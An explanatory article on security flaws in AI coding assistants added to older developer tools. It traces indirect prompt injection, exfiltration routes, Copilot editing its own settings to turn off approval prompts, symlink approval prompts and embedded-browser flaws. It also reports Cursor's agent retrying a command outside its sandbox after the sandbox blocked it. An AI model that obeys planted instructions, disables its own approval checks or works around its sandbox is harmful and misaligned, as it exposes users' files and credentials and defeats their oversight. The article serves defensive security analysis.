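# The security record of AI assistants added to existing developer tools

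## What changes when an AI assistant is added to an existing developer tool?

Programmers spend most of the working day in a few kinds of software: an editor for writing code, a database client for inspecting data, a chat platform for talking to colleagues, and a code host such as GitHub or GitLab for storing and reviewing code. Most of these products are older than the AI assistants their makers have been adding since 2023. At first the assistants answered questions, and later they could also edit files, run commands, query databases and post comments. An assistant that can take such actions is an agent, and the older product around it is the host tool. A retrofitted assistant is an AI feature that a company has added to a host tool whose design and security rules predate it.

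Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, divide the history of coding assistants into three generations: code completion from 2020 to 2022, chat from 2022 to 2024, and agents since then. The security risk has grown over that time because an agent may take a bad action before anyone reviews it, whereas a bad code suggestion does nothing until a person accepts it.

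### Which products count

GitHub Copilot is the most familiar AI assistant added to existing developer tools. It works in Microsoft's VS Code and Visual Studio, in JetBrains editors, and on GitHub itself. JetBrains also has its own agent, Junie, which uses the editor's existing code index, build settings, test runners and debugger, and connects to any databases the user has already configured there (JetBrains, 2026). Amazon Q Developer is a plug-in that customers have used in VS Code, JetBrains editors, Eclipse and Visual Studio, according to Sharma's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*. The newest of the group is the AI Assistant in pgAdmin, a widely used client for PostgreSQL databases, which was introduced with version 9.13 in March 2026 (pgAdmin, 2026). The other two are Slack AI, which began rolling out in February 2024 (Slack, 2024), and GitLab Duo.

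Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Code and Codex fall outside the definition because they are purpose-built AI tools. Their makers designed them around an agent, in some cases by forking an existing editor (starting a separate product from a copy of its source code). Those makers could in principle write the security rules with an agent in mind, though a fork inherits much from the editor it copies. Purpose-built tools are a useful comparison because a flaw that also appears in them cannot be explained by retrofitting alone.

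The groups are getting harder to tell apart. VS Code can now run Claude and Codex as alternative harnesses (the software that runs an agent and connects its model to tools). Microsoft warns in its security guidance for VS Code that neither can enforce the controls a company sets for Copilot, and VS Code disables both where those controls apply unless an administrator permits them. Amazon is moving its customers from one group to the other by replacing Q Developer with Kiro, its newer agent-centred product. AWS stopped new sign-ups for Q Developer on 15 May 2026 and will end support for the editor plug-ins on 30 April 2027.

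### One request, step by step

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, a security researcher's account of Copilot's agent mode as of mid-2025, uses a harmless request to show where the risk arises. A user asks Copilot what a certain GitHub issue is about. An issue is a bug report or request on a project's page, and strangers can usually post one on a public project.

1. The user types the question into the chat panel in VS Code.

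2. VS Code gathers context. It collects relevant files from the open project, adds some information about the user and the files in use, and appends a description of every tool the model may ask for. Outsiders' text can enter here for the first time, because other people may have written the project files. Users can also attach a file or web page themselves. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the model processes such an attachment as a prompt that comes before the user's own.

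3. The model proposes a tool call. A language model can only generate text, so its reply is a structured request for the surrounding software to do something, in this case to fetch the issue. VS Code passes the request to an MCP server, a connector that follows the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside tools and data.

4. The connector fetches the issue. VS Code may first show an approval prompt, a dialog that asks the user to allow this one action. The user's permissions come into play at this step, since the connector works with the GitHub access that the user has given it, private projects included.

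5. VS Code adds the text of the issue to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. Outsiders' text enters here for the second time, and now it may come from someone the user has never heard of. The model either writes an answer or proposes another tool call. If it proposes another call, steps 4 and 5 repeat, again with the user's permissions.

6. The chat panel displays the answer. Even this step can move data. If an answer includes an image from another website, displaying it sends a request to that site, and the image's address can carry private information with it. A link can do the same once the user clicks.

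The other host tools use the same loop with different parts. pgEdge's *AI Features in pgAdmin*, for example, describes an assistant with three tools that look up the structure of the database and a fourth that runs queries. Queries are meant to run in a read-only transaction and return at most 1,000 rows, and the assistant stops after 20 rounds of tool calls by default. It leaves any change to the data as a draft for the user to run. The assistant gets its access from the user's own database connection, and text from outsiders can reach it through any row that holds something a customer typed into a form.

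Before the assistant was added, people only read a stranger's issue or a customer's comment, so the host tool only had to control who could see it and display it safely. Developers tend to keep those rules unchanged when they add an assistant. Slack, for instance, built its AI search on its existing search code and fetches messages with the access rights of the person asking. Those rights don't cover whether the model should act on the contents of a message that the person is allowed to read.

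### Indirect prompt injection

Attackers exploit that gap through indirect prompt injection. They place instructions in content that an assistant will read, so that the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker needs no account on the victim's system and never prompts the assistant directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

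In SQL injection, an older and similar problem, an attacker types text into a web form and the database executes part of it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database cannot interpret the input as an instruction. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Nothing in that process separates tokens that are commands from tokens that are data.

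VS Code labels each message it sends to Copilot as coming from the system, the user or a tool. But GitHub's researcher points out that the service behind Copilot then combines the messages into a single text prompt for the model. The labels can influence what the model does with the text, but they cannot enforce anything.

Developers can reduce the number of successful attacks by training models to give the user's instructions priority, marking outside content more clearly, or screening it for suspicious wording. In the GitHub tests, models often ignored planted instructions at first. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist them, but the researcher could still trick it reliably. Later models may well do better, but David C's objection applies to any model, and so does the one in Willison (2025), *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can rephrase a blocked instruction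 and try again, and Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that a filter that catches 95% of attacks earns a failing grade in web security.

If nobody can make the model reliable on this point, ordinary software around it should limit what it can do, whatever it outputs. David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the established term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. One simple rule, which David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, an assistant that had just read a stranger's issue could do only what the stranger could.

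Retrofitted assistants mostly work the other way round. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* states that Duo's chat agents have the same access to GitLab as the user who started the session, and they keep that access no matter who wrote the text they are processing. In a retrofit, much of the "ordinary software around the model" is the host tool, which its makers designed before it contained a model that could be confused. This is the main reason to study retrofits separately. Every AI product shares the model's weakness, but in a retrofit the strength of the barriers around the model depends on decisions that may be many years old.

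### Three conditions for data theft

Planted instructions do not always lead to harm. Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- the assistant has access to private data;
- it reads untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- it has some way to send information out.

Security people call the theft exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. This kind of theft fails if any one of the conditions is missing.

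The GitHub request above can meet all three. The user's computer holds private code and access tokens, the issue is untrusted, and agent mode includes tools that contact websites. Developers already had private files, strangers' bug reports and a network connection before 2023, often on the same screen, but they had no program that would read the bug report, open the files and contact the website in one uninterrupted loop. A person had to carry information from one step to the next, and would probably have been suspicious of a request for a password in a bug report.

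Developer tools readily meet all three conditions. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* explains that agents in a user's editor run without isolation from the rest of the machine. Duo's own file tools are limited to the project, but the shell commands it runs can reach every file, including those outside the project. The agent can also make network requests and read nearly all the environment variables, where passwords are often kept. According to GitLab's threat guidance, chat agents on the website and in editors meet all three conditions when their tools aren't strictly limited, and security then "relies primarily on human approval". The automated jobs that Duo runs on GitLab's build system have narrower access, and a sandbox blocks outside communication. Vendors can therefore choose whether an agent meets all three conditions, and can choose differently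 for two parts of the same product.

Willison's conditions describe only data theft. An agent that can run commands could also delete files or allow remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code of their choosing on someone else's computer, and neither requires any data to leave. GitLab's version of the list allows for these harms by widening the third condition to any action the agent takes without human approval. It also counts changes to outside systems as well as access to private data.

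The three conditions also help in judging fixes. Willison lists more than a dozen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat in 2024, and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data left. This is sensible because that route is normally the easiest of the three conditions to remove. But the model remains just as likely to follow planted instructions, so the fix is incomplete if data can leave by another route.

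### How flaws become public, and which do not

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one vulnerability. It often comes with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Most researchers practise coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the vendor and publish it after a fix or an agreed delay.

Workspace trust is a protection in the editor itself that relies on a single decision by the user, whether to trust the contents of a project folder. The original reasoning, given in VS Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021), is that the editor cannot detect whether code is malicious, but the user knows where it came from. An untrusted folder stays in Restricted Mode, where VS Code tries to prevent its code from running automatically. The current edition of *Workspace Trust* adds AI agents to the list of features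 that this mode turns off.

The number of published flaws is a poor guide to how many exist, because it depends on where researchers looked. In August 2025 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a daily report on one AI tool or another, a series that Willison, in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, called "fantastic and horrifying". A monthly count of reports would show a spike that August because of one person's publishing schedule. A single project, IDEsaster, likewise accounts for more than 30 flaws in AI-equipped editors. The pgAdmin assistant had been available for only nine months by December 2026, so a short list of flaws there would be weak evidence that its design is sound.

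Vendors decide which reports count as security issues. Each has a threat model, a statement of which attackers and situations its product is meant to withstand, and a report that falls outside it may get no fix. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* says the vendor will not release a fix because it believes Workspace Trust should deal with the problem and so does not regard it as a security issue. Techzine reported that GitLab took a similar view of some prompt injection in Duo, and Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, recounts that Slack called the search behaviour behind one report intended. The same is true of purpose-built tools. Google lists some data theft through its Antigravity editor as a known issue and pays no bounty for reporting it, which gives researchers less reason to look for it.

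Fixes can be as hard to trace as flaws. When Cato Networks described an attack on Atlassian's MCP server in June 2025, Willison could not tell whether Atlassian had responded with a fix. Slack, GitLab.com and GitHub run largely on their vendors' servers, where the vendor can fix a flaw without users installing anything. This protects all users at once, but unless the vendor announces the fix, outsiders may be unable to learn when the flaw was closed or how long it had been open.

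## How did assistants in code editors come to leak files and run commands?

Code editors have left a fuller public record than hosted services because they run on the developer's computer, where researchers can inspect them, and because vendors usually have to release a new version to fix them. Much of the record comes from IDEsaster, a study that the security researcher Ari Marzouk published in December 2025. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for building and debugging programs.) Over six months, Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI-equipped editors and the assistants that plug into them, and 24 of the flaws had CVE numbers at publication, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The flaws let attackers steal data or run code remotely by combining prompt injection with legitimate features of the product.

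### Old features that an agent can trigger

Marzouk mainly argues that vendors left the editor itself out of their threat models. They considered the model and its tools, but treated the editor's older features as safe because they had been there for years. An editor does many things without confirmation. For example, it reloads its settings when a settings file changes, and it can run build tasks that a project defines. This was reasonable when only the developer could trigger these features, but an agent that can write files can trigger them too, possibly on a stranger's instructions.

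Approval prompts don't necessarily help, because they apply only to tool calls. Editing a file in the open project seems low-risk, so a vendor may allow it without a prompt. If the editor then starts a program in response to the change, the user isn't asked to approve it because there is no further tool call.

The researcher who tested Copilot's agent mode for GitHub found two leaks in VS Code that fit this argument. One was in the tool that fetches web pages. It asked for approval before contacting a website unless the site was on VS Code's list of trusted domains, which Microsoft had meant to protect a different part of the editor. The check also looked for a text pattern in the address instead of working out which site the address led to, so an outside site could pass as a trusted one. The other leak was in Simple Browser, a small browser inside VS Code for testing websites on the developer's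 own machine. It could also open outside websites, and the agent could use it without approval.

Text planted in a GitHub issue could make Copilot read the user's GitHub access token from disk and send it to an attacker through either tool. The pattern-matching error is an ordinary programming mistake that could occur in any product, but reusing the trusted list and giving an agent a local preview tool that also reached the internet are the kind of oversight Marzouk describes. Microsoft separated the fetch tool from the trusted list, and VS Code now asks before either tool opens a new address.

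Some of VS Code's developers see this differently. In February, Visual Studio Magazine (2026) reported an exchange about malicious projects between security researchers and a VS Code team member who posts as Tyriar. A researcher wanted a specific warning when a project contains a tasks file, which can hold commands for the editor to run. Tyriar said that Microsoft planned to change the relevant default in version 1.109, but that trusting a folder allows more than just tasks. Tyriar thought the workspace trust dialog already covered the wider risk, and that "it's really on the user" not to dismiss it.

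On this account, Microsoft did include the editor in its threat model and put the dangerous features behind workspace trust. That defence is fair when the danger is in the folder itself, but much weaker for an agent. A developer can have good reason to trust a project and then ask the assistant about a stranger's issue or a web page, so the hostile text arrives after the trust decision. Tyriar also said that the core editor cannot determine everything that trust enables, since extensions "could do all sorts of things". If so, nobody can write a complete list of the features that an agent must not touch, which is a problem for any fix that relies on one.

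### How much does "every product tested" prove?

Marzouk told The Hacker News that the most surprising result was that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested". An attack chain is a series of steps that together cause the harm, and a "universal" one worked in many products with only small changes.

The Hacker News names eight of the products. GitHub Copilot and JetBrains' Junie were added to existing editors. So were Roo Code and Cline, which are agents that other developers supply as VS Code extensions. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are purpose-built forks of VS Code, and Zed is an editor with its own code. The eight products are therefore based on only three editors, six of them on VS Code.

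This affects how much can be inferred from finding flaws in every product. If a share *p* of all AI-equipped editors had flaws of this kind, the chance of finding them in all of *n* products, picked independently and at random, would be *p* to the power *n*. With eight products, that chance is below 5% if *p* is less than about 69%, so the result would be good evidence that most such products had the flaws. With three independent editors, the threshold falls to about 37%. Even that overstates the strength of the evidence, because the list consists of popular products and is not a random sample.

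The 24 CVEs can represent fewer than 24 different mistakes, because vendors normally get separate numbers for the same mistake in separate products. A universal attack chain is by definition one mistake that many vendors made. The word "affected" covers both a product that could leak a file and one that could run an attacker's code.

Even without a random sample, the study supports the narrower claim that in the second half of 2025 several leading companies, working separately, had all missed the same thing. Carelessness at one company can't explain that. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are purpose-built tools, but their results also fit Marzouk's explanation because each contains most of an older editor.

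Junie's presence on the list is evidence that the problem is not limited to the VS Code family and Microsoft's code, though it is only one product from one other company. Junie works through its editor's existing build and debugging tools, the sort of features that Marzouk thinks vendors wrongly assumed were safe.

Marzouk works at Microsoft, according to the podcast Resilient Cyber. Microsoft makes Copilot and competes with most of the other companies on the list. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Copilot is on the list too and Microsoft's advisories credit Marzouk, under the spelling Marzuk, with finding flaws in it.

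### Copilot could change its own permissions

The clearest example in a retrofit is CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot that Microsoft disclosed in August 2025. Johann Rehberger, the researcher who published a report a day that month, described it in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*. It came from several design decisions that each made some sense:

1. VS Code stores some of its settings in a file inside the project folder, so a project can carry its own configuration.

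2. In agent mode, Copilot could create and change files in the project without approval. VS Code showed the user each change with a choice to keep or undo it, but by then the new version was already on disk. GitHub's researcher points out that choosing "keep" did nothing. Microsoft had done this deliberately, so that the agent could work through several files step by step.

3. VS Code reloaded the settings as soon as the file changed.

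4. One of those settings turned off approval prompts for all the agent's tools, including the one that runs commands. Microsoft called it experimental, but it was present in the ordinary version of VS Code.

Copilot needed the user's approval to run a command, but it could change the setting that required this approval without asking. An attacker who planted instructions in a source file, web page or issue that Copilot read could make it turn off the approval requirement and then run code on the developer's computer. Rehberger demonstrated this on Windows and macOS.

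The attack depended on the model following planted instructions, but the design fault was in the editor. A program should not be able to edit its own restrictions. Before agent mode, VS Code had little reason to enforce this inside a trusted project, because changes to the settings normally came from the developer or colleagues. Agent mode allowed the model to edit the same settings file, and VS Code treated the model's changes as if the developer had made them.

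Rehberger told Microsoft that the fault let the agent not only turn off approval but also write to the tasks file and add MCP servers, either of which could lead to running code. Developers often use several agents on one project, and those agents tend to keep their configuration files in the same folder, so one agent could loosen the rules for another. Rehberger also warned of a virus that would plant its instructions in a developer's other projects and spread as colleagues downloaded them.

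Microsoft credits Rehberger, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Marzouk with finding the flaw, and GitHub's researcher came across the same weakness through a different change to the settings. The test material in GitHub's account is dated late May 2025, a month before Rehberger's report of 29 June. This fits Microsoft's statement to him that it already knew of the issue. Rehberger thinks design flaws of this kind "should be easily caught during threat modeling", and the number of people who caught this one supports that view.

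### Microsoft's repair and the ways around it

Microsoft's official entry, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives little idea of what the company repaired. Dated 12 August, it lists a severity of 7.8 and a fix in version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022. It does not list VS Code, which is a separate product. Microsoft revised the entry twice in September, both times only to change the acknowledgements. An administrator who relied on it would not have learned that the flaw affected VS Code, where Rehberger had demonstrated it.

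Rehberger reports that the August updates fixed the problem, but does not explain what changed in VS Code. GitHub explains some of the changes. VS Code first stopped the agent from editing files outside the open project. A stronger protection, still in testing at the time, would require the agent to ask before editing sensitive files such as configuration files.

That protection reached ordinary users on 11 September 2025 with VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). By default, the agent now had to ask before changing common system folders, files outside the project, or "dotfiles", whose names begin with a dot and which often hold configuration. Users could adjust which files and folders required approval.

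Microsoft also renamed the setting that turned off all approval prompts and deliberately did not carry over users' old choices, so anyone who had switched it on had to do so again. Users now saw a warning the first time they tried to use it. Microsoft explained that people had been turning the setting on without thinking enough about the consequences, and that some had wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically.

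After these changes, the agent again needed a person's approval to change its own permissions. It could still edit the settings file, so the protection depended on VS Code recognising every sensitive file and checking every way of writing to one. Two months later Microsoft disclosed that some ways of writing to these files bypassed the check.

On 11 November 2025, VS Code's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) described a flaw, CVE-2025-62222, that could let a prompt-injected agent get past the check and edit the settings file again. Microsoft fixed this by guarding newly created files in the same way as changes to existing ones. A project need not have a settings file until someone creates one, so the gap was not an obscure case. A second VS Code advisory with the same title and date gives a different fix, validating the file paths that the agent gives to its editing tools. A check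 that misreads a path, which is a file's address on the disk, may protect the wrong file.

Both advisories therefore describe an incomplete fix. Microsoft's suggested workaround in the first was to "avoid including untrusted input or context in your agent loop". That advice is hard to follow with an assistant sold partly for its ability to read issues and web pages.

Microsoft published a related entry that month, CVE-2025-62453, also about bypassing VS Code's protection of sensitive files. In its example, someone with access to a project adds a malicious file and waits for a colleague to ask Copilot to review it. Microsoft classed the weakness as improper validation of generative AI output, which is more informative than most labels in the series because it places the fault in the software that accepted the model's output.

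On 20 November Microsoft disclosed another flaw in Copilot and VS Code, CVE-2025-64660, which Marzouk includes among the IDEsaster cases. stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists it as improper access control. CVE-2026-45482, a way around a security feature in Copilot Chat, followed in June 2026. stack.watch's *Microsoft Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) classes it as path traversal, which means that a crafted path leads outside the folder a program is supposed to stay in. Its resemblance to the path problem of November suggests that the earlier repair may have failed, but the class alone doesn't show that it did.

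### Command injection in the Copilot plug-ins

Another group of Copilot flaws involves command injection, which programmers have known about for decades. In command injection, a program builds a command from text it has not checked properly, and part of that text runs as a separate command. With an assistant, the unchecked text can come from the model, which may have taken it from an attacker, so the code that passes the model's output to the computer has to treat it as untrusted.

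Copilot's plug-in for JetBrains editors received three CVEs for remote code execution between December 2025 and July 2026. The plug-in is GitHub's product and Microsoft publishes its advisories, so these flaws are not evidence about JetBrains' own assistants, Junie and AI Assistant. Microsoft patched the second flaw in February 2026, on the same day as Copilot flaws in Visual Studio and VS Code. The table compares these flaws with a VS Code flaw from August 2026.

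| Published | CVE | Host tool | Weakness class | Severity | Microsoft's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | CVE-2025-64671 | JetBrains editors | Command injection | 8.4 | Planted instructions could add commands to ones the user had auto-approved |
| 10 February 2026 | CVE-2026-21516 | JetBrains editors | Command injection | 8.8 | None beyond the class |
| 10 February 2026 | CVE-2026-21256 | Visual Studio | Command injection | 8.8 | Prompt injection could make tools run unintended commands |
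| 10 February 2026 | CVE-2026-21523 | VS Code | Race condition | 8.0 | The same explanation, word for word |
| 14 July 2026 | CVE-2026-50510 | JetBrains editors | Improper restriction of file and resource names | 7.8 | None beyond the class |
| 11 August 2026 | CVE-2026-70335 | VS Code | Operating-system command injection | 7.8 | Planted instructions could make the agent run commands without confirmation |

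The December flaw is the easiest of the three JetBrains flaws to understand. Users can let the agent run certain commands without asking each time. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot for Jetbrains Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), which credits Marzouk, explains that an attacker could attach further commands to the permitted ones. Prompt injection supplied the text, but the plug-in had evidently approved the whole line because it recognised part of it. This is a conventional mistake, and the usual remedy is to check everything that will run.

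The February flaw has the same class as the earlier one and affects the same plug-in, but Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot for Jetbrains Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) doesn't explain what went wrong, so it's unclear whether the mistake was the same. Its account of the attack is also inconsistent. The severity score treats the flaw as exploitable over a network, while the accompanying answer explains why Microsoft rated it as local. That answer also appears in the December entry, so it may be standard text that nobody adapted.

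The July flaw is in a different class, which is slight evidence against a simple repeat. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reproduces Microsoft's one-sentence description, that the plug-in did not properly restrict the names of files and other resources. That could mean almost anything from a badly checked file path to a program with a misleading name. Copies of the record also differ on who could exploit the flaw. In STAR Labs' version, the attacker needs some existing access and the user need not do anything. In OffSeq's *CVE-2026-50510* (2026), with data from late November, the attacker needs no access but the user must take some action. Microsoft may have corrected the record between the two versions.

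The advisories give too little detail to show whether the three JetBrains flaws share a cause, or whether any of them resulted from an incomplete fix of an earlier one. Different people reported each flaw, but the flaws could still be related, because several researchers can find the same fault independently, as they did with CVE-2025-53773.

The February flaws in Microsoft's own editors show a related difficulty, because Microsoft explained two different kinds of flaw in the same way, which reveals little about either. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the Visual Studio flaw to prompt injection that makes tools run unintended commands. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) gives an identical explanation for the VS Code flaw, although that flaw is a race condition, in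 which a program checks something and then acts on it later, after it may have changed.

*Multiple vulnerabilities in Microsoft GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026), an entry in Cybersecurity Help's vulnerability database, gives a more specific account. It attributes the race condition to a VS Code terminal feature that sends automatic replies. The feature could run commands repeatedly in folders the user had trusted earlier, and this behaviour carried over to other folders until the user opened a new window. Cybersecurity Help also lists a fourth flaw in Microsoft's editors from that day, CVE-2026-21518, in which VS Code did not always require workspace trust before starting MCP servers. If these accounts are right, both flaws are closer to IDEsaster than to textbook command injection, because they arose from how the editor's own features and trust rules interacted with the newer software.

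Microsoft gave a clearer explanation of a new flaw in August 2026. *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* explains that an attacker could plant instructions in a web page, a project file or a tool's response, and that the agent could then run commands on the user's machine without asking. CVE-2025-53773, which Microsoft had disclosed almost exactly a year earlier, had also let text from a stranger lead Copilot to run commands the user had never approved. One of the two people Microsoft credits for the new report, Tarek Nakkouch, had also reported the Visual Studio flaw in February. Microsoft rated exploitation of the new flaw "more likely", whereas it had rated the December and February flaws "less likely", and fixed it in version 1.132.1. The entry does not identify which check failed.

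## Why did approval and trust prompts not protect users?

Several of Microsoft's fixes for Copilot relied on approval prompts, each covering one action. Claude Code long used such prompts for nearly everything it did. By default, it asked before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Workspace trust applies to a whole folder, so one approval covers everything in it and most of what the editor later does with the folder.

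An approval prompt protects users only if it appears before the action, describes the action correctly and gets the user's attention. For workspace trust to work, users must be able to tell a safe folder from a dangerous one and say no without giving up too much. Two studies published in 2026 found popular products that did not meet these conditions.

### GhostApproval: prompts that named the wrong file

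*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, is about symbolic links. A symbolic link looks like an ordinary file but points to another file elsewhere on the disk, so a program that writes to the link changes the other file. Unix programmers have known for decades that this is dangerous when a program checks only the link's name. A project from a stranger can contain such links.

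All six coding assistants that Wiz tested could follow a link out of the project and change a file elsewhere on the developer's computer. Some of those files control who can log in or what runs when a terminal opens, so the flaw could lead to remote code execution.

Amazon Q Developer and Augment are add-ons to existing editors. Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity are forks of VS Code, so they also contain much of an older editor. But Wiz found the same behaviour in Claude Code, which Anthropic built as a separate tool, so retrofitting alone can't explain it. The products differed in what they showed the user.

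| Product | What the user saw | Outcome by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the change | AWS released a fix on 27 May and later assigned CVE-2026-12958 |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the change | Its maker, Cognition, acknowledged the report but had released no fix |
| Claude Code | A prompt that named the link | Anthropic declined the report; newer versions show a warning |
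| Cursor | A preview that named the link | Cursor released a fix in version 3.0 and assigned CVE-2026-50549 |
| Antigravity | A prompt that named the link | Google released a fix on 22 May and was considering a CVE |
| Augment | No prompt | Augment acknowledged the report but had released no fix |

Users of Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity could refuse the change, but the prompt named a harmless-looking project file instead of the file that would change. Reading it carefully would not have helped. In Claude Code, the model's displayed reasoning had correctly identified the real target, but the prompt left it out. Wiz saw the same kind of reasoning in Amazon Q and Augment. The editor didn't need a model to find the real target, because an operating system can report where a link leads.

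Amazon Q and Windsurf saved the change before the user could decide. An undo button works well for ordinary code, which usually does nothing until someone runs it, but may come too late for a file that takes effect as soon as it is saved. Copilot's agent mode in VS Code also saved its edits before offering a choice, so at least two retrofitted assistants had this design.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes the Amazon Q flaw as a missing check on symbolic links. It rates the severity 7.8 under version 3 of the scoring system and 8.5 under version 4. The entry does not mention whether Amazon Q saves changes before asking the user, so AWS may have added the check and kept the undo button. The flaw was in a background program that all of Amazon Q's editor plug-ins share. According to the AWS statement that Wiz published, this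 program updates itself unless the customer's network blocks the update.

SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz. Wiz may therefore be biased when it contrasts Google's fix with Anthropic's refusal, although it did rate the flaw in Google's own product as critical.

### EMBRACE: browsers with looser rules

Many AI coding tools now contain a browser that the agent can use to read documentation or preview a web page it has built. On 29 October 2026, the security company Forever Security published a study of the browsers in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. Forever named the pattern EMBRACE, for an embedded browser that people trust like a real one.

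Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, sets out three rules that ordinary browsers enforce because any page might be hostile:

- a page cannot run commands on the user's computer;
- a page opened from a local file cannot read the user's other files;
- only the browser decides what the address bar shows.

The vendors had loosened their embedded browsers so the assistant could preview local projects or read the contents of a tab. In each of the five products, Forever found that one of these rules no longer held.

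In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, the rule about local files let a page in a malicious project read private files elsewhere on the computer after a single click by the user. Copilot's browser let a page display a false address, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, adds that the agent received the false address too. GitHub had found and fixed this flaw itself on 13 October, before Forever reported it.

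A web page could get Cursor to run a command on the developer's computer. The attack involved an approval prompt, but the page had prepared everything so that one press of Enter was enough. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent then tried again outside the sandbox, although nothing on the page had told it to. Cornelißen reports that the attack's success depended on the model, and that Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October.

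VS Code and Codex had no fix when Forever published. OpenAI told The Register that it knew of the Codex problem and was working on a solution, and no later update is known. Microsoft had declined the VS Code report. The release highlights in Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.145*, *Visual Studio Code 1.146* and *Visual Studio Code 1.149*, the last dated 2 December, list no fix to the embedded browser. This is weak evidence that the hole remains open, since vendors often leave security fixes out of their highlights, but users have no good reason to assume that Microsoft has closed it. Claude Desktop's status is unclear because neither Forever nor Anthropic has said whether a fix exists.

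Forever sells software that monitors AI agents, so its report is partly an advertisement, as Cornelißen notes, while finding the technical details well documented.

### How people answer approval prompts

GhostApproval raises the question of how much an accurate prompt would have helped. Anthropic published the best figures on this in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most of its subscription plans. In this mode, an automated classifier, rather than the user, reviews individual actions.

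Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A rate this high does not prove that human review isn't working, although Resilient Cyber had earlier cited an Anthropic figure of 93% as proof of that. If one prompt in a hundred concerned something harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

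A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to a summary of Anthropic's results on the blog of Hyrax, a software company, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

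The decline during a session is to be expected if users develop approval fatigue, Anthropic's term for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also fits Microsoft's experience in 2025, when users turned off VS Code's prompts too readily.

This evidence calls for caution because Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and testers may be less careful than developers whose own passwords are at stake. Hyrax also emphasizes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through prompts by reflex. But developers can reject a plan because they want the work done another way, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

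Even with a generous allowance for these problems, 13.6% is very low. If it is roughly right for ordinary users, better wording will prevent only a small share of attacks. Wiz recommends that vendors work out a link's real target before they show the prompt, warn clearly when it lies outside the project, and never write to disk before the user agrees. Those changes take little work, and without them even the most careful user has no chance of stopping the attack, but they do little for someone who has stopped reading the prompts. Seeing a change also doesn't guarantee that the user can stop it in time. Tom's Hardware reports in *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* that data leaked in one of the cases despite a preview of the edit.

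The classifier did much better than people, but it still let 116 dangerous commands through. Willison's objection to imperfect filters applies here too.

### Does trusting a folder make the user responsible?

Microsoft and Anthropic both declined Forever's reports, saying that the user had trusted the project folder. Tenable had received much the same answer about the flaw it found in Copilot Chat.

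Anthropic gave Wiz a similar answer on GhostApproval but cited two decisions by the user. Claude Code makes the user confirm that they trust a directory before a session starts, and in Wiz's scenario the user then approved the edit. Anthropic concluded that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model" and closed the report.

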